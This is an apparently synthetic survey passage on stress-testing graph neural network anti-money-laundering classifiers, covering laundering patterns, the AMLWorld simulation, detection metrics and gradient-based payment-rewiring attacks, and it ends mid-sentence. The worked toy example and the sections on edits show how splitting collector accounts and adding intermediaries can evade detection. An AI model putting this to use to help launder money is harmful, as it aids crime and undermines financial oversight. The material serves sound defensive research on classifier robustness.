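# Robustness and stress-testing of anti-money-laundering classifiers against adversarial changes to transaction graphs

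## How graph neural networks screen payments for money laundering

Anti-money laundering (AML) is the detection and prevention of attempts to disguise the criminal origin of funds. Banks monitor their customers' payments for signs of laundering, and most monitoring systems still apply fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit above a set amount. Machine-learning classifiers can supplement those rules. Graph neural networks (GNNs), one family of these classifiers, score a payment or an account using its own details and those of the accounts and payments connected to it.

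Launderers can partly control that second source of information. Someone who controls several accounts can send money by a different route, which changes the surroundings of every account on that route. The robustness of an AML classifier is the degree to which it still detects laundering after such changes. A stress test measures robustness by comparing the classifier's performance under specified adverse changes with its performance on unchanged data.

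*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that $0.8 to $2.0 trillion is laundered each year, or 2–5% of world output. Most of it goes undetected. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, cites an estimate that puts the success rate of anti-money-laundering work as low as 0.2%.

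### The stages and shapes of laundering

The usual description of laundering has three stages. Placement brings criminal money into the financial system, often as cash. Layering moves it between accounts so that its origin becomes hard to trace. Integration spends it in ways that look lawful, such as on wages, supplies or property. In a short case from the simulator that Östman and colleagues built, account A receives illicit money, sends parts of it to B, C and D, keeps the rest, and later spends some of what it kept outside the network. If the money reaches A as cash, the bank has no record of the placement. A transaction graph shows the transfers to B, C and D best, so research on GNNs concentrates on layering.

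Layering tends to produce a few recurring shapes. A laundering scheme, meaning a connected set of illicit payments that serves one laundering purpose, may take any of these forms:

| Shape | Path of the money |
|---|---|
| Fan-out | A pays B, C and D |
| Fan-in | B, C and D pay A |
| Gather-scatter | B, C and D pay A, which then pays E, F and G |
| Scatter-gather | A pays B, C and D, and each of them pays E |
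| Cycle | A pays B, B pays C, C pays A |
| Bipartite | A and B pay C, D and E |
| Stack | A and B pay C and D, which in turn pay E and F |

The order of payments is also part of a scheme's shape. In a cycle, each payment must follow the one before, and in a scatter-gather, the intermediaries must receive the money before they can pass it on. The schemes are small. In the largest low-crime dataset that Altman and colleagues released, a fan-in averages about 7 payments and a scatter-gather about 15.

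None of these shapes proves laundering by itself. An employer paying wages creates a fan-out, and a shop taking payments from customers creates a fan-in. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2023) points out that the patterns are also common among innocent transactions, so a detector has to learn which combinations of shape, amount and timing suggest laundering. In that same large dataset, only about a fifth of the illicit payments belong to one of the standard patterns. The rest look like ordinary business, for instance when a criminal boss pays staff or suppliers with dirty money.

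### Payments as a graph, and the AMLWorld data

A transaction graph treats accounts as nodes and payments as directed edges from payer to payee. Two accounts often deal with each other more than once, so the graph has to be a multigraph, which keeps every payment between them as a separate edge with its own amount, time, currency and payment format. Most of this research uses simulated data, in which over 91% of transactions are between pairs of accounts with several payments in the same direction, according to *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026).

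Merging those payments into one edge would lose information, and so would pooling all incoming payments regardless of sender. If an account receives three payments of 400 from one sender and a single payment of 900 from another, the largest payment comes from the second sender, but the first sent more in total, at 1,200. A model that pools the payments cannot identify the largest sender.

Banks rarely publish customers' transactions because of privacy law, confidentiality and commercial interest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who introduce a newer synthetic benchmark in *TransXion*, explain that even released data would be poorly labelled, because most laundering goes unnoticed and an investigator has to confirm each case. Researchers therefore work mostly with simulated data, apart from a few blockchain datasets such as Elliptic, a partly labelled graph of Bitcoin transactions.

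AMLWorld, by Altman and colleagues, is the most important simulation here. It models banks, companies and individuals that earn, spend and pay each other. Some have criminal income from sources such as smuggling or extortion, and the program tracks that income through every later transfer. If A pays B $100 of illicit money and B passes $50 of it to C, both payments are labeled illicit. The simulated data therefore has complete labels, which no bank has for its real transactions.

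AMLWorld comes in three sizes, each with a higher (HI) and a lower (LI) share of illicit payments. Most experiments on robustness use the two small sets. Heijmans and colleagues count 515,088 accounts and 5,078,345 payments in Small HI, with 0.102% of the payments (roughly 5,200) illicit. They count 705,907 accounts and 6,924,049 payments in Small LI, with 0.051% of the payments (roughly 3,500) illicit. Researchers train a model on the earlier payments and test it on the later ones, keeping the earlier ones in the graph as context. They also withhold account numbers so that the model cannot memorise which accounts were involved in illicit payments.

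It is hard to say how closely the simulated data match real banking. In a study of 180 million transactions at an Italian bank, which Altman and colleagues use for comparison, gather-scatter and scatter-gather laundering made up about 1 payment in 21,000. In their own largest low-crime dataset, the rate is 1 in 21,440. This agreement is reassuring about frequency but is little evidence that the simulated routes and amounts resemble real ones. The data also give a model the payments of all banks, whereas a single bank has only those of its own customers. When Altman and colleagues restricted each bank to its own part of the graph, detection generally got worse.

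### Measuring detection

Accuracy, the share of payments that a model labels correctly, is a poor measure when illicit payments are this rare. If 1,000 of a million payments are illicit, a model that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate but catches none of them. A model that flags 1,500 payments, 600 of them illicit, raises 900 false alarms and misses 400 illicit payments, so its accuracy is slightly lower, at 99.87%.

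Precision and recall bring out the difference. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are illicit, here 600 of 1,500, or 40%. Recall is the share of illicit payments that the model flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 + 0.6} = 0.48$$

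All of these depend on a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. A lower threshold usually catches more laundering but also raises more false alarms. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises that trade-off over all thresholds. It equals 1 for a model that ranks every illicit payment above every licit one. For a random ranking, it is about the share of payments that are illicit, which is 0.001 in this example. Some papers report a closely related measure, average precision (AP).

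Heijmans and colleagues prefer PR-AUC to the better-known area under the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of licit payments that the model wrongly flags. In the example, that share looks negligible at 900 out of 999,000, or 0.09%, but these false alerts make up six in ten of all the alerts an investigator has to read.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured over payments or schemes. Payment recall is the share of illicit payments that the model flags, while scheme recall is the share of schemes in which it flags at least one payment. If the model flags one of the 15 payments in a scatter-gather scheme, payment recall for that scheme is 7% and scheme recall is 100%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether one alert would lead an investigator to the other payments.

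### Message passing

A GNN gives each account a list of numbers, its state, and revises it in rounds. In every round each payment carries a message from payer to payee, made from the payer's state and the payment's own features. The payee's node combines the incoming messages into one summary, then computes a new state from that summary and the old state. In symbols, for an account $v$ in round $t$:

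$$a^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{(h^{(t-1)}(u),\, e_p) : p \text{ is a payment from some account } u \text{ to } v\}\big)$$

$$h^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h^{(t-1)}(v),\, a^{(t)}(v)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the state of an account, $e_p$ holds the features of payment $p$, and $a$ is the summary. The braces denote a collection that keeps duplicates, so two identical payments count twice. AGG must return the same result regardless of the order of the messages. UPDATE is a small neural network whose weights are learned during training.

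After one round, the state of an account reflects its direct payers, and after two rounds it also reflects their payers. The AMLWorld models usually stop at two. Many of them also update each payment's features between rounds, using the states of the payer and payee. A last step uses the payment's features and those two states to score how likely the payment is to be illicit. Using every neighbour of a busy account would be slow, so Egressy and colleagues sampled about 100 neighbours at each of two steps.

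### Fitting the network to payments

The basic scheme misses some patterns, so Egressy and colleagues combined three additions meant to catch them and called the result Multi-GNN. They first ran controlled tests of each addition on artificial graphs by having the network decide whether a node belonged to a given shape.

Reverse message passing aggregates an account's incoming and outgoing payments separately and uses both summaries to update the account's representation. If messages travel only from payer to payee, that representation contains no information about the payments the account makes, so the network cannot detect a fan-out at its source. Sending messages both ways over the same edges does not help, because the network then cannot distinguish incoming from outgoing payments. On the task of recognising nodes with many outgoing edges, reverse message passing raised the F1 score of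 a standard GNN from 44% to 99%.

Port numbers distinguish repeated payments by one counterparty from payments by many. Each of an account's counterparties has a number, and all payments from the same sender carry the same number. If an account receives ten payments and the highest number is 2, the payments came from two senders. Every payment carries two port numbers, one identifying the payee among the payer's counterparties and the other identifying the payer among the payee's.

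The numbering is arbitrary in principle, and *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* (2026), a theoretical study of the same additions, stresses that the network has no control over which numbering it gets. Egressy and colleagues fix the order by the time of first payment, but performance still depends on the numbering. When Bilgi and Atasu (2024) shuffled the numbers at test time in *MEGA*, the F1 score of one Multi-GNN model on Small HI fell from 67% to 64%. The score of FraudGT, which uses the same additions in a different type of network, fell from 76% to 62%.

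Ego identifiers help the network detect cycles by marking the account at the centre of the neighbourhood under study. If the mark comes back along a chain of payments, the account may lie on a cycle. The marks alone are enough to detect cycles of two or three payments. For longer ones, the network can confuse a true cycle with a walk that doubles back on itself, and F1 on four-payment cycles was only 53%. With all three additions, F1 on these cycles reached 97%. Ego identifiers also raised F1 on scatter-gather patterns from 68% to 97%. Egressy and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expressive GNN with all three additions can in theory detect any directed pattern, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

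### GIN and PNA

Two versions of Multi-GNN appear throughout the robustness experiments, and they differ chiefly in how they aggregate. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the messages up:

$$h^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\varepsilon)\,h^{(t-1)}(v) + \sum_{p} m_p\Big)$$

where $m_p$ is the message of payment $p$, MLP is a small neural network and $\varepsilon$ is a number that training sets. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), which introduced GIN, gives the reason for a sum. An average cannot tell one payment of 500 from three payments of 500, and a sum can.

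Summing messages can also lose information. An account that receives 100 and 900 has the same total as an account that receives 500 twice. A network that transforms the amounts before adding them can often separate the two cases, but this is not guaranteed in general for continuous quantities such as amounts. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a guarantee would require as many different aggregators as the receiving node has neighbours. Principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA) uses four: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the messages, each rescaled by the number of payments. For an account with forty incoming payments, PNA still loses some detail, but less than a single sum would.

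Egressy and colleagues report how much each step improves detection on AMLWorld. The first two columns give F1, and the others give payment recall by shape on Small HI. All values are percentages. "Lone" payments are illicit payments that belong to no standard shape.

| Model | F1, Small HI | F1, Small LI | Fan-in | Cycle | Scatter-gather | Lone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 28.7 | 7.9 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 4.3 |
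| with reverse messages | 46.8 | 16.0 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 72.8 | 2.4 |
| and port numbers | 56.9 | 23.8 | 67.5 | 48.5 | 82.9 | 1.1 |
| and ego identifiers (Multi-GIN) | 57.2 | 22.1 | 87.8 | 50.5 | 90.0 | 1.9 |
| Multi-PNA | 64.6 | 30.7 | 85.4 | 61.6 | 93.7 | 0.5 |

The models find most laundering payments that belong to a scatter-gather pattern but almost none that stand alone, so the overall score depends heavily on how much of the laundering in a dataset follows a pattern. Ego identifiers are very useful on the artificial graphs but barely change F1 here, perhaps because two rounds of message passing are too few to detect long cycles.

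GNNs are also not far ahead of older methods. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no splits, reached an F1 of 63% on Small HI and 27% on Small LI when Altman and colleagues gave them hand-made counts of cycles and scatter-gathers. Those counts match the shapes that the simulator plants, an advantage a bank would not have. The newer MEGA design of Bilgi and Atasu combines each sender's payments and then combines the senders, so it doesn't need port numbers. Its PNA version reached 74% on Small HI and 46% on Small LI. Even with no attempt to deceive it, the best of these models is much weaker on Small LI, where the illicit rate is half that of Small HI.

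### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

An evasion attack takes place after a model is trained and changes the data it judges without changing the model. For example, a launderer arranges new payments so that they score low. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that training produces a worse model. In banking, the same payments could do both if the current model misses them and they later enter the next model's training data with a "licit" label. Most of the experiments on AML concern evasion.

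Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change in the graph would affect each score. In Heijmans and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also has the whole transaction graph and the true labels. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and must rely on the model's outputs, a substitute model, or general knowledge of how these systems behave.

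A real launderer is much closer to the black-box case, knowing a few accounts well but very little about the bank's model or its other customers. Heijmans and colleagues defend the white-box assumption as a worst case that gives a cautious estimate of robustness against weaker attackers. However, if the search for damaging changes misses the worst one, the estimate will overstate the model's robustness to white-box attacks.

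## What a launderer can change and how each change reaches the classifier

A launderer usually has many ways to move the same money, and a classifier will score some of them lower than others. Evasion is the search for one that scores low enough, which makes it an optimisation problem. Let $G$ be the transaction graph that would exist without any attempt at evasion, and let the permitted set $\mathcal{P}(G)$ contain every graph that the launderer could bring about instead. The trained model, whose parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, gives each payment or account $i$ a score $s_\theta$ and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The launderer then looks for

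$$\min_{\tilde G\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(G)}\ \sum_{i\,\in\, I(\tilde G)} \mathbf{1}\big[s_\theta(\tilde G, i)\ \ge\ \tau\big]$$

where $I(\tilde G)$ is the set of illicit items in the altered graph $\tilde G$, and the term in the sum is 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of illicit items that the model flags. If a single alert would expose a whole scheme, the launderer needs the sum for that scheme to be zero.

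Studies differ mainly in which changes to the graph they allow. Heijmans and colleagues allow only rewiring, which redirects a payment to a different receiving account and keeps its sender. The attack budget $\Delta$ is the maximum number of rewirings. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, study a gang that adds accounts so that a detector misclassifies its existing fraudulent ones. The KAIST Big Data Intelligence Lab's slides on this work set separate budgets for new accounts and new connections. Every new connection must involve at least one new account, and nothing already in the graph changes.

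A percentage budget for a launderer's changes is hard to interpret unless it states which payments the percentage refers to. In AMLWorld's Small HI dataset, 10% of the illicit payments is about 520 payments, while 10% of all payments is over 500,000.

Even if an attacker can change only a few payments, there are too many possible graphs to try one by one. The test period of Small HI has 1,611 illicit payments, and Heijmans and colleagues allow each to be redirected to any of 6,355 new receivers. That gives about ten million ways to redirect one payment and about 50 trillion ways to redirect two. An attacker who knows the model can use its gradients to narrow the search, and other attackers need cruder methods.

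### Limits on the launderer

Launderers can redirect payments only from accounts that they or their accomplices control, and experimenters have to guess from the labels which accounts those are. In their main AML experiment, Heijmans and colleagues treat every account that ever sends or receives an illicit payment as a criminal account, and they let the attacker rewire any illicit payment to any of these accounts. This is generous to the attacker because it pools the accounts of unrelated launderers. It can also include a supplier whom a criminal pays for ordinary goods, because AMLWorld labels a payment illicit whenever it carries dirty money. In *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Clark (2025) also assumes that the launderer controls every account with an illicit payment, but edits each connected group of illicit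 payments separately, so the groups never exchange accounts.

The money imposes limits too, since an account cannot pay out funds it does not have. For every controlled account $v$ and every time $t$,

$$b_v \;+ \sum_{p \text{ into } v,\; t_p \le t} x_p \;-\; \sum_{p \text{ out of } v,\; t_p \le t} (x_p + c_p)\ \ \ge\ 0$$

where $b_v$ is the opening balance and $x_p$, $t_p$ and $c_p$ are the amount, time and fee of payment $p$. This condition covers both the conservation of funds and their order in time: without other funds or credit, money that arrives on Tuesday cannot pay for a transfer on Monday.

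Enough of the money must also reach its destination by the time the launderer needs it. Every extra account on the route adds a delay and often a fee or an accomplice's commission. If each account reduces the amount by 2%, €6,000 becomes €5,880 after one account and about €5,762 after two.

Published experiments only partly apply these conditions. Heijmans and colleagues leave the amount and time of each rewired payment unchanged. A payment may therefore reach an account that has already made its last transfer, while the original recipient may make an onward transfer without the funds to cover it. Clark keeps the source and destination of the funds roughly the same and respects the order of payments. Chen and colleagues, who edit illicit schemes to make their benchmark harder, require valid endpoints, non-negative amounts and a consistent time order. A graph can meet all three requirements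 even if some accounts pay out more than they ever had.

Limited knowledge of the model doesn't change which graphs a launderer is permitted to produce, but it makes one that evades the classifier harder to find and recognise. Clark models a launderer with limited knowledge by placing edits at random within a scheme, without consulting the model's scores. An experiment's threat model consists of these assumptions about knowledge and control, together with the attacker's aim and budget.

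### The kinds of edit

Each edit reaches the classifier through message passing. In the table, $a(v)$ again denotes the summary of account $v$'s incoming messages, and $e_p$ denotes the features of payment $p$.

| Edit | Direct effect on message passing |
|---|---|
| Rewiring a payment | One message leaves the old payee's summary $a(v)$ and enters the new payee's |
| Adding an intermediary | The payee receives its message from a new account, and everyone further back is one step more distant |
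| Splitting an account | Several accounts share the messages that one account used to receive |
| Merging accounts | One summary now combines messages that used to go to several accounts |
| Changing amounts or timing | The features $e_p$ change, and with them the content of the messages |

Rewiring never changes how many payments an account makes, and it barely changes how many different accounts it pays. Heijmans and colleagues found that their attack had almost no effect on detecting those two patterns. Replacing the sender instead would affect them, but the attacker would need another account with the money to make the payment.

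Intermediaries exploit the small number of rounds, usually two: one extra account on the route can push a group of payers out of range.

The effect of splitting an account depends on how its payments are divided. If each payer uses only one of the new accounts, each new account receives fewer messages. Clark's version of the split copies the account and connects both copies to all the original payers and payees, which increases the number of payments. Clark's merging rule joins two accounts that pay each other, so the payment between them disappears from the graph.

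Changing an amount affects each aggregation method differently. If a payer replaces one payment of 900 with three payments of 300 to the same account, the total is still 900, and the payer keeps the same port number because it is still a single counterparty. But the payee now receives three messages, and the largest amount among them has fallen to 300. A payment's time is itself a feature, and it can also affect port numbers, because Egressy and colleagues number an account's counterparties by the date of their first payment. Heijmans and colleagues leave the amounts and times of existing payments unchanged, as does Clark, but Chen and colleagues adjust both within feasible ranges.

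### A worked example

A toy classifier shows how these edits interact. Every account starts with a value of 1. In each of two rounds, it adds to its own value the current values of the accounts that pay it. Its final value is its score, and the classifier flags any account that scores 8 or more.

Six money mules, people who lend their accounts to a launderer, each pay a collector C, and C pays D. Every account starts with a value of 1, and in each round it adds the previous values of the accounts that pay it. C rises to 1 + 6 = 7 in the first round and 7 + 6 = 13 in the second. D rises to 1 + 1 = 2 and then to 2 + 7 = 9. The mules stay at 1 because nobody pays them. The classifier flags C and D.

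The launderer now splits C into two collectors with three mules each. After one round, each collector has a value of 4 and D has 3. After two rounds, each collector has 4 + 3 = 7 and escapes detection, but D has 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, which makes it more conspicuous than before the split.

Next, the launderer puts one intermediary between each collector and D. Each intermediary has a value of 2 after the first round and 2 + 4 = 6 after the second. D has a value of 3 after the first round. In the second, it adds only 2 from each intermediary, so it ends at 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the classifier flags nothing.

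| Arrangement | Each collector | Each intermediary | D | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One collector | 13 | none | 9 | C and D |
| One collector, one intermediary | 13 | 9 | 4 | C and the intermediary |
| Two collectors | 7 | none | 11 | D |
| Two collectors, two intermediaries | 7 | 6 | 7 | Nobody |

The pattern follows from a short formula. After two rounds, an account's score is

$$1 + 2 \times (\text{its payers}) + (\text{its payers' payers})$$

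Splitting C gives D two direct payers instead of one and leaves its six payers' payers unchanged, so D's score rises by 2. Adding the intermediaries moves the six mules three steps away from D, so D's payers' payers are then just the two collectors. An intermediary without the split hides D but not C, and the intermediary becomes a new target. Because an edit can hide one account and expose another, a launderer has to consider the whole scheme at once. Someone who knew that large collectors attract alerts, but did not know the scoring rule, might well stop after the split and leave D exposed.

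The successful arrangement has a price: three more accounts, three more payments and one more step before the money arrives.

Such reasoning is much less reliable for a trained model. The toy model only counts payers, so it would flag any shop with four customers, which would score 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A trained model also uses amounts, times, currencies and payment formats, and it has learned from labelled examples which combinations suggest laundering. An extra payment can only raise scores in the toy model, but it may lower them in a trained model because learned weights can be negative.

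The models that Heijmans and colleagues attack also pass messages backward, from a payment's recipient to its sender, so a mule's state reflects the collector it pays. Each payment's score depends on the accounts at both ends. One edit can therefore change the scores of many payments in both directions along the route, including payments by innocent customers nearby.

### Changing a feature and producing it

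All of these edits change payments, whereas many attacks in the wider literature change the numbers that a model takes as input. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects (Android apps in its experiments), from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers computed from those objects. An attacker may know exactly which numbers would fool the model and still have no way to build an object that has them. Pierazzi and colleagues call working back from numbers to objects the inverse feature-mapping problem.

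*The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) describes the same problem on the Ethereum blockchain. The detector's inputs are computed from the transaction record, so a fraudster can change them only by making and paying for valid transactions.

Suppose a model uses the average amount an account receives. The account has received four payments of 900, and an average of 600 would escape detection. In feature space, the attacker sets the average directly to 600. With real payments, they could add four payments of 300, which would bring the average to 4,800 ÷ 8 = 600. But this would also double the number of payments, raise the total by 1,200, lower the smallest payment from 900 to 300, and raise the standard deviation from 0 to 300. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They may help or hurt the attacker, and they are often impossible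 to calculate in advance.

Rewiring a payment in a graph is closer to a real action than overwriting an average, but it also has side effects. Suppose an account's payers X, Y and Z have port numbers 1, 2 and 3, in order of first payment. If all of X's payments are rewired to other accounts, Y's port number falls to 1 and Z's to 2. This changes the messages from Y and Z, even though their own payments are the same as before.

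Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results that help interpret such experiments. A real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the real-world limits on the features. If one does exist, and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change through some real action, then a real attack must exist. An exhaustive search that finds no feature-space attack therefore shows that the model is safe from real attacks within the same limits, but a launderer may be unable to carry out an attack that the search does find.

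They also list four things that the designer of a real attack must specify: the available changes, the purpose that the changes must preserve, how plausible the result looks to a person, and which automatic cleaning steps it must survive. For payments, the cleaning might merge all accounts with the same owner before the model runs. If the two collectors in the toy example belonged to one customer, that step would recombine them into a single account with a score of 13.

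### Whether an altered payment is still illicit

An experiment can count a payment the classifier misses as a successful evasion only if the payment is still illicit after the edit. Heijmans and colleagues argue that labels remain correct after rewiring because the rewired illicit payments still run between criminal accounts and the licit payments are unchanged.

The argument works for the rewired payment but is weaker for the payments that come after it. AMLWorld labels a payment illicit when its money traces back to a crime. For example, A might pay B $100 of criminal money, and B might pass $50 of it on to C. If A's payment is rewired to E, B's $50 no longer comes from A's crime but keeps its illicit label. Any later payment that E makes with the $100 should become illicit but may keep a licit label. Chen and colleagues avoid some of these labeling errors by carrying labels along the path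 of the funds when they place an edited scheme among normal payments.

Edits that add or remove payments also change the number of illicit payments used to calculate recall. At Clark's highest setting, adding intermediaries raised the number of illicit payments in the test data by 80% and splitting raised it by 181%, while merging cut it by 52%. The toy scheme grows from 7 payments to 10. If a model flagged three payments in each version, its payment recall would fall from 43% to 30%.

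The shape of a transaction pattern cannot establish whether it is laundering. *The Shape of Deceit* (Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, points out that a company paying a person who then pays another company may be ordinary business, while the same chain with a shell company in the middle may be layering. Different shapes, such as a funnel and a chain, can also serve the same laundering purpose. The paper also suggests that changing one account from personal to business can turn laundering into something benign. Such a change can make the payments look benign, but it does not make money from a crime lawful.

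This gap between what a payment is and what the data show about it also affects how to judge the model. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studied the gap on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, where nodes connect more often to their own class and have features that hint at it. Gosch and colleagues knew how the graphs were generated, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after an edit. In one setting, the best possible classifier was right 68% of the time from features alone and 92% with the connections as well. In that setting, connecting a node to one member of the other class changed the most likely class of 9% of test nodes, and three such connections changed it for 47%. A model that kept its original prediction for those nodes would have looked robust while being wrong, which Gosch and colleagues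 call over-robustness.

They therefore count an altered graph as adversarial only if the model was right before the edit and its answer changes while the best available answer stays the same. This definition doesn't fit laundering well. If a launderer reshapes a scheme until it matches a payroll in every recorded detail, even a perfect classifier would have no grounds for an alert, but the money is still criminal and the bank has still missed it. A fall in recall can thus reflect a fault in the model or a loss of evidence, and better training can fix only the model. Where evidence is missing, the bank needs other data, such as what it knows about the customer.

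### What "unnoticeable" means in a graph

Research on image classifiers usually requires an attack to be unnoticeable, meaning that a person sees the same picture before and after. People can't compare transaction graphs by eye in this way, because software can draw the same accounts and payments in many different arrangements, and a drawing of five million payments is illegible.

Researchers therefore compare statistics of the original and altered graphs, such as how many connections each node has or how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other. If a statistical test finds no significant difference, they call the attack unnoticeable. Gosch and colleagues show that such tests can miss large changes. Repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's number of connections.

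Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested four measures of how noticeable an attack on a graph is, using Cora, a standard network of scientific papers and their citations. They generated four times as many candidate edges as the attack needed, then chose the ones that changed a given measure least. The measured noticeability fell by 64% to 100%, while the damage to the classifier shrank by at most 2 percentage points. With edges chosen this way, none of the four measures detected the attack until the added edges exceeded 10% of the original number of edges.

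That threshold is too high to be useful for laundering. Illicit payments make up about 0.1% of Small HI, so a launderer could rewire all of them and alter only about one payment in a thousand. Heijmans and colleagues penalize changes to the number of short cycles in some experiments, but not in those on AMLWorld, and they acknowledge that an attack that preserves those counts could still stand out in other statistics.

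A bank's investigators also look at customers more than at whole graphs. The accounts that Clark's edits create deal only with other members of the scheme, which is odd for a real customer. Chen and colleagues instead give each role in a scheme to an account whose usual activity fits it. In the toy example, the two intermediaries score only 6, but each receives a single payment and passes it straight on, which an investigator could notice without graph statistics.

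## Worst-case rewiring of payments by an attacker who knows the model

A few trials were enough to beat the toy classifier, but a trained model has far more weights, and a launderer can choose among millions of rewirings. An attacker who knows the weights can narrow the choice with gradients, which measure how fast each score would change if a payment shifted slightly from one recipient toward another. *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, develops a gradient-based attack on models that keep parallel payments separate and tests it on artificial patterns. The later paper by Heijmans and colleagues extends the attack to PNA and to AMLWorld.

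### Earlier attacks on graphs

The method builds on four attacks designed for simpler graphs, such as citation networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which alters a few connections or features so that a model misclassifies one chosen node. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack that lowers accuracy across the whole graph by calculating how each edit to the training graph would affect the trained model. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied projected gradient descent (PGD), which gives every possible edit a probability, improves the probabilities in small steps and then samples edits from them. PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, which takes around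 20 GB of memory for a graph of only 19,717 nodes, according to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021). That paper's alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), considers a limited selection of pairs at a time.

Newer attacks are not necessarily much stronger. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom et al., 2026) compared seven attacks under one protocol in more than 453,000 experiments. The attackers did not know the model and worked from a substitute. On the Cora citation network, with one edit per target, PR-BCD made a standard GNN misclassify 32% of the targets, Nettack 30% and PGD 29%, differences too small to rank the three. A crude baseline that picks edits based on nodes' features and numbers of connections reached 13%.

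Most of these attacks add and delete connections. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019) proposed rewiring as a less noticeable edit because it preserves the numbers of nodes and edges. Heijmans and colleagues also use rewiring because, with a fixed number of payments, the search always adjusts the same set of variables. Rewiring suits laundering better than deletion does, since a launderer can send future payments elsewhere but, as Heijmans points out, cannot erase a settled payment from the bank's records.

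### One column for each payment

All four earlier attacks represent the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for each node. An entry is 1 if the row's node connects to the column's node and 0 otherwise. If A pays B three times, the matrix still contains a single 1 for that connection, so an attacker can delete the connection but cannot redirect only the second payment. Writing 3 instead of 1 would record the number of payments, but not each one's amount, time and currency.

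Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix instead, which has one row for each account and one column for each payment. The payer's entry is −1 and the payee's is 1. If A pays B twice and B pays C once, and D is another account, the matrix is:

| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two payments from A to B have separate columns, so an attacker can move either one alone.

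The matrix also gives message passing a form that an attacker can differentiate. The usual programs go through a list of payments and look up the two accounts of each. There is no gradient for replacing account 17 with account 18 in such a list. Heijmans and colleagues split the incidence matrix into $B_{\text{src}}$, which has a 1 for each payment's payer, and $B_{\text{dst}}$, which has a 1 for its payee. For Multi-GIN, the messages and their sums are then

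$$M = \phi\big(B_{\text{src}}^{\top} H + Z\big), \qquad \text{summaries} = B_{\text{dst}}\,M$$

where $H$ holds the states of the accounts, $Z$ holds the features of the payments, and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first product gives each payment the state of its payer. The second adds up the messages that reach each payee, so B's summary is the message of payment 1 plus the message of payment 2. Exchanging the two matrices gives the reverse messages.

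Every score is now calculated from matrix entries that are ordinary numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to each entry. PNA's minimum and maximum do not change smoothly with these entries, so Heijmans and colleagues use smooth approximations during the search and restore the exact functions to evaluate the final graph.

### Turning rewirings into probabilities

A payment either moves or stays, which leaves no small steps for a gradient to guide. The attack therefore gives each payment $j$ a probability $p_j$ of moving and, if it moves, a probability $Q_{ji}$ of going to account $i$. The payer and the original payee are not eligible as new recipients. The payment's column in the incidence matrix becomes

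$$\hat B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the payer} \\ 1 - p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original payee} \\ p_j\,Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose payment 1 in the example has a 40% probability of moving and, if it moves, a 75% probability of going to C and a 25% probability of going to D. Its column changes from (−1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In effect, B receives 60% of the message, C 30% and D 10%. No such payment could exist, but the model can still score it, and the scores change smoothly with the probabilities.

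The attacker also needs a smooth measure of success, since the number of missed payments changes only in whole steps. For AMLWorld, Heijmans and colleagues use the tanh margin from Geisler and colleagues. If the model gives a payment a score $z_{\text{licit}}$ for being licit and $z_{\text{illicit}}$ for being illicit, the attacker tries to raise

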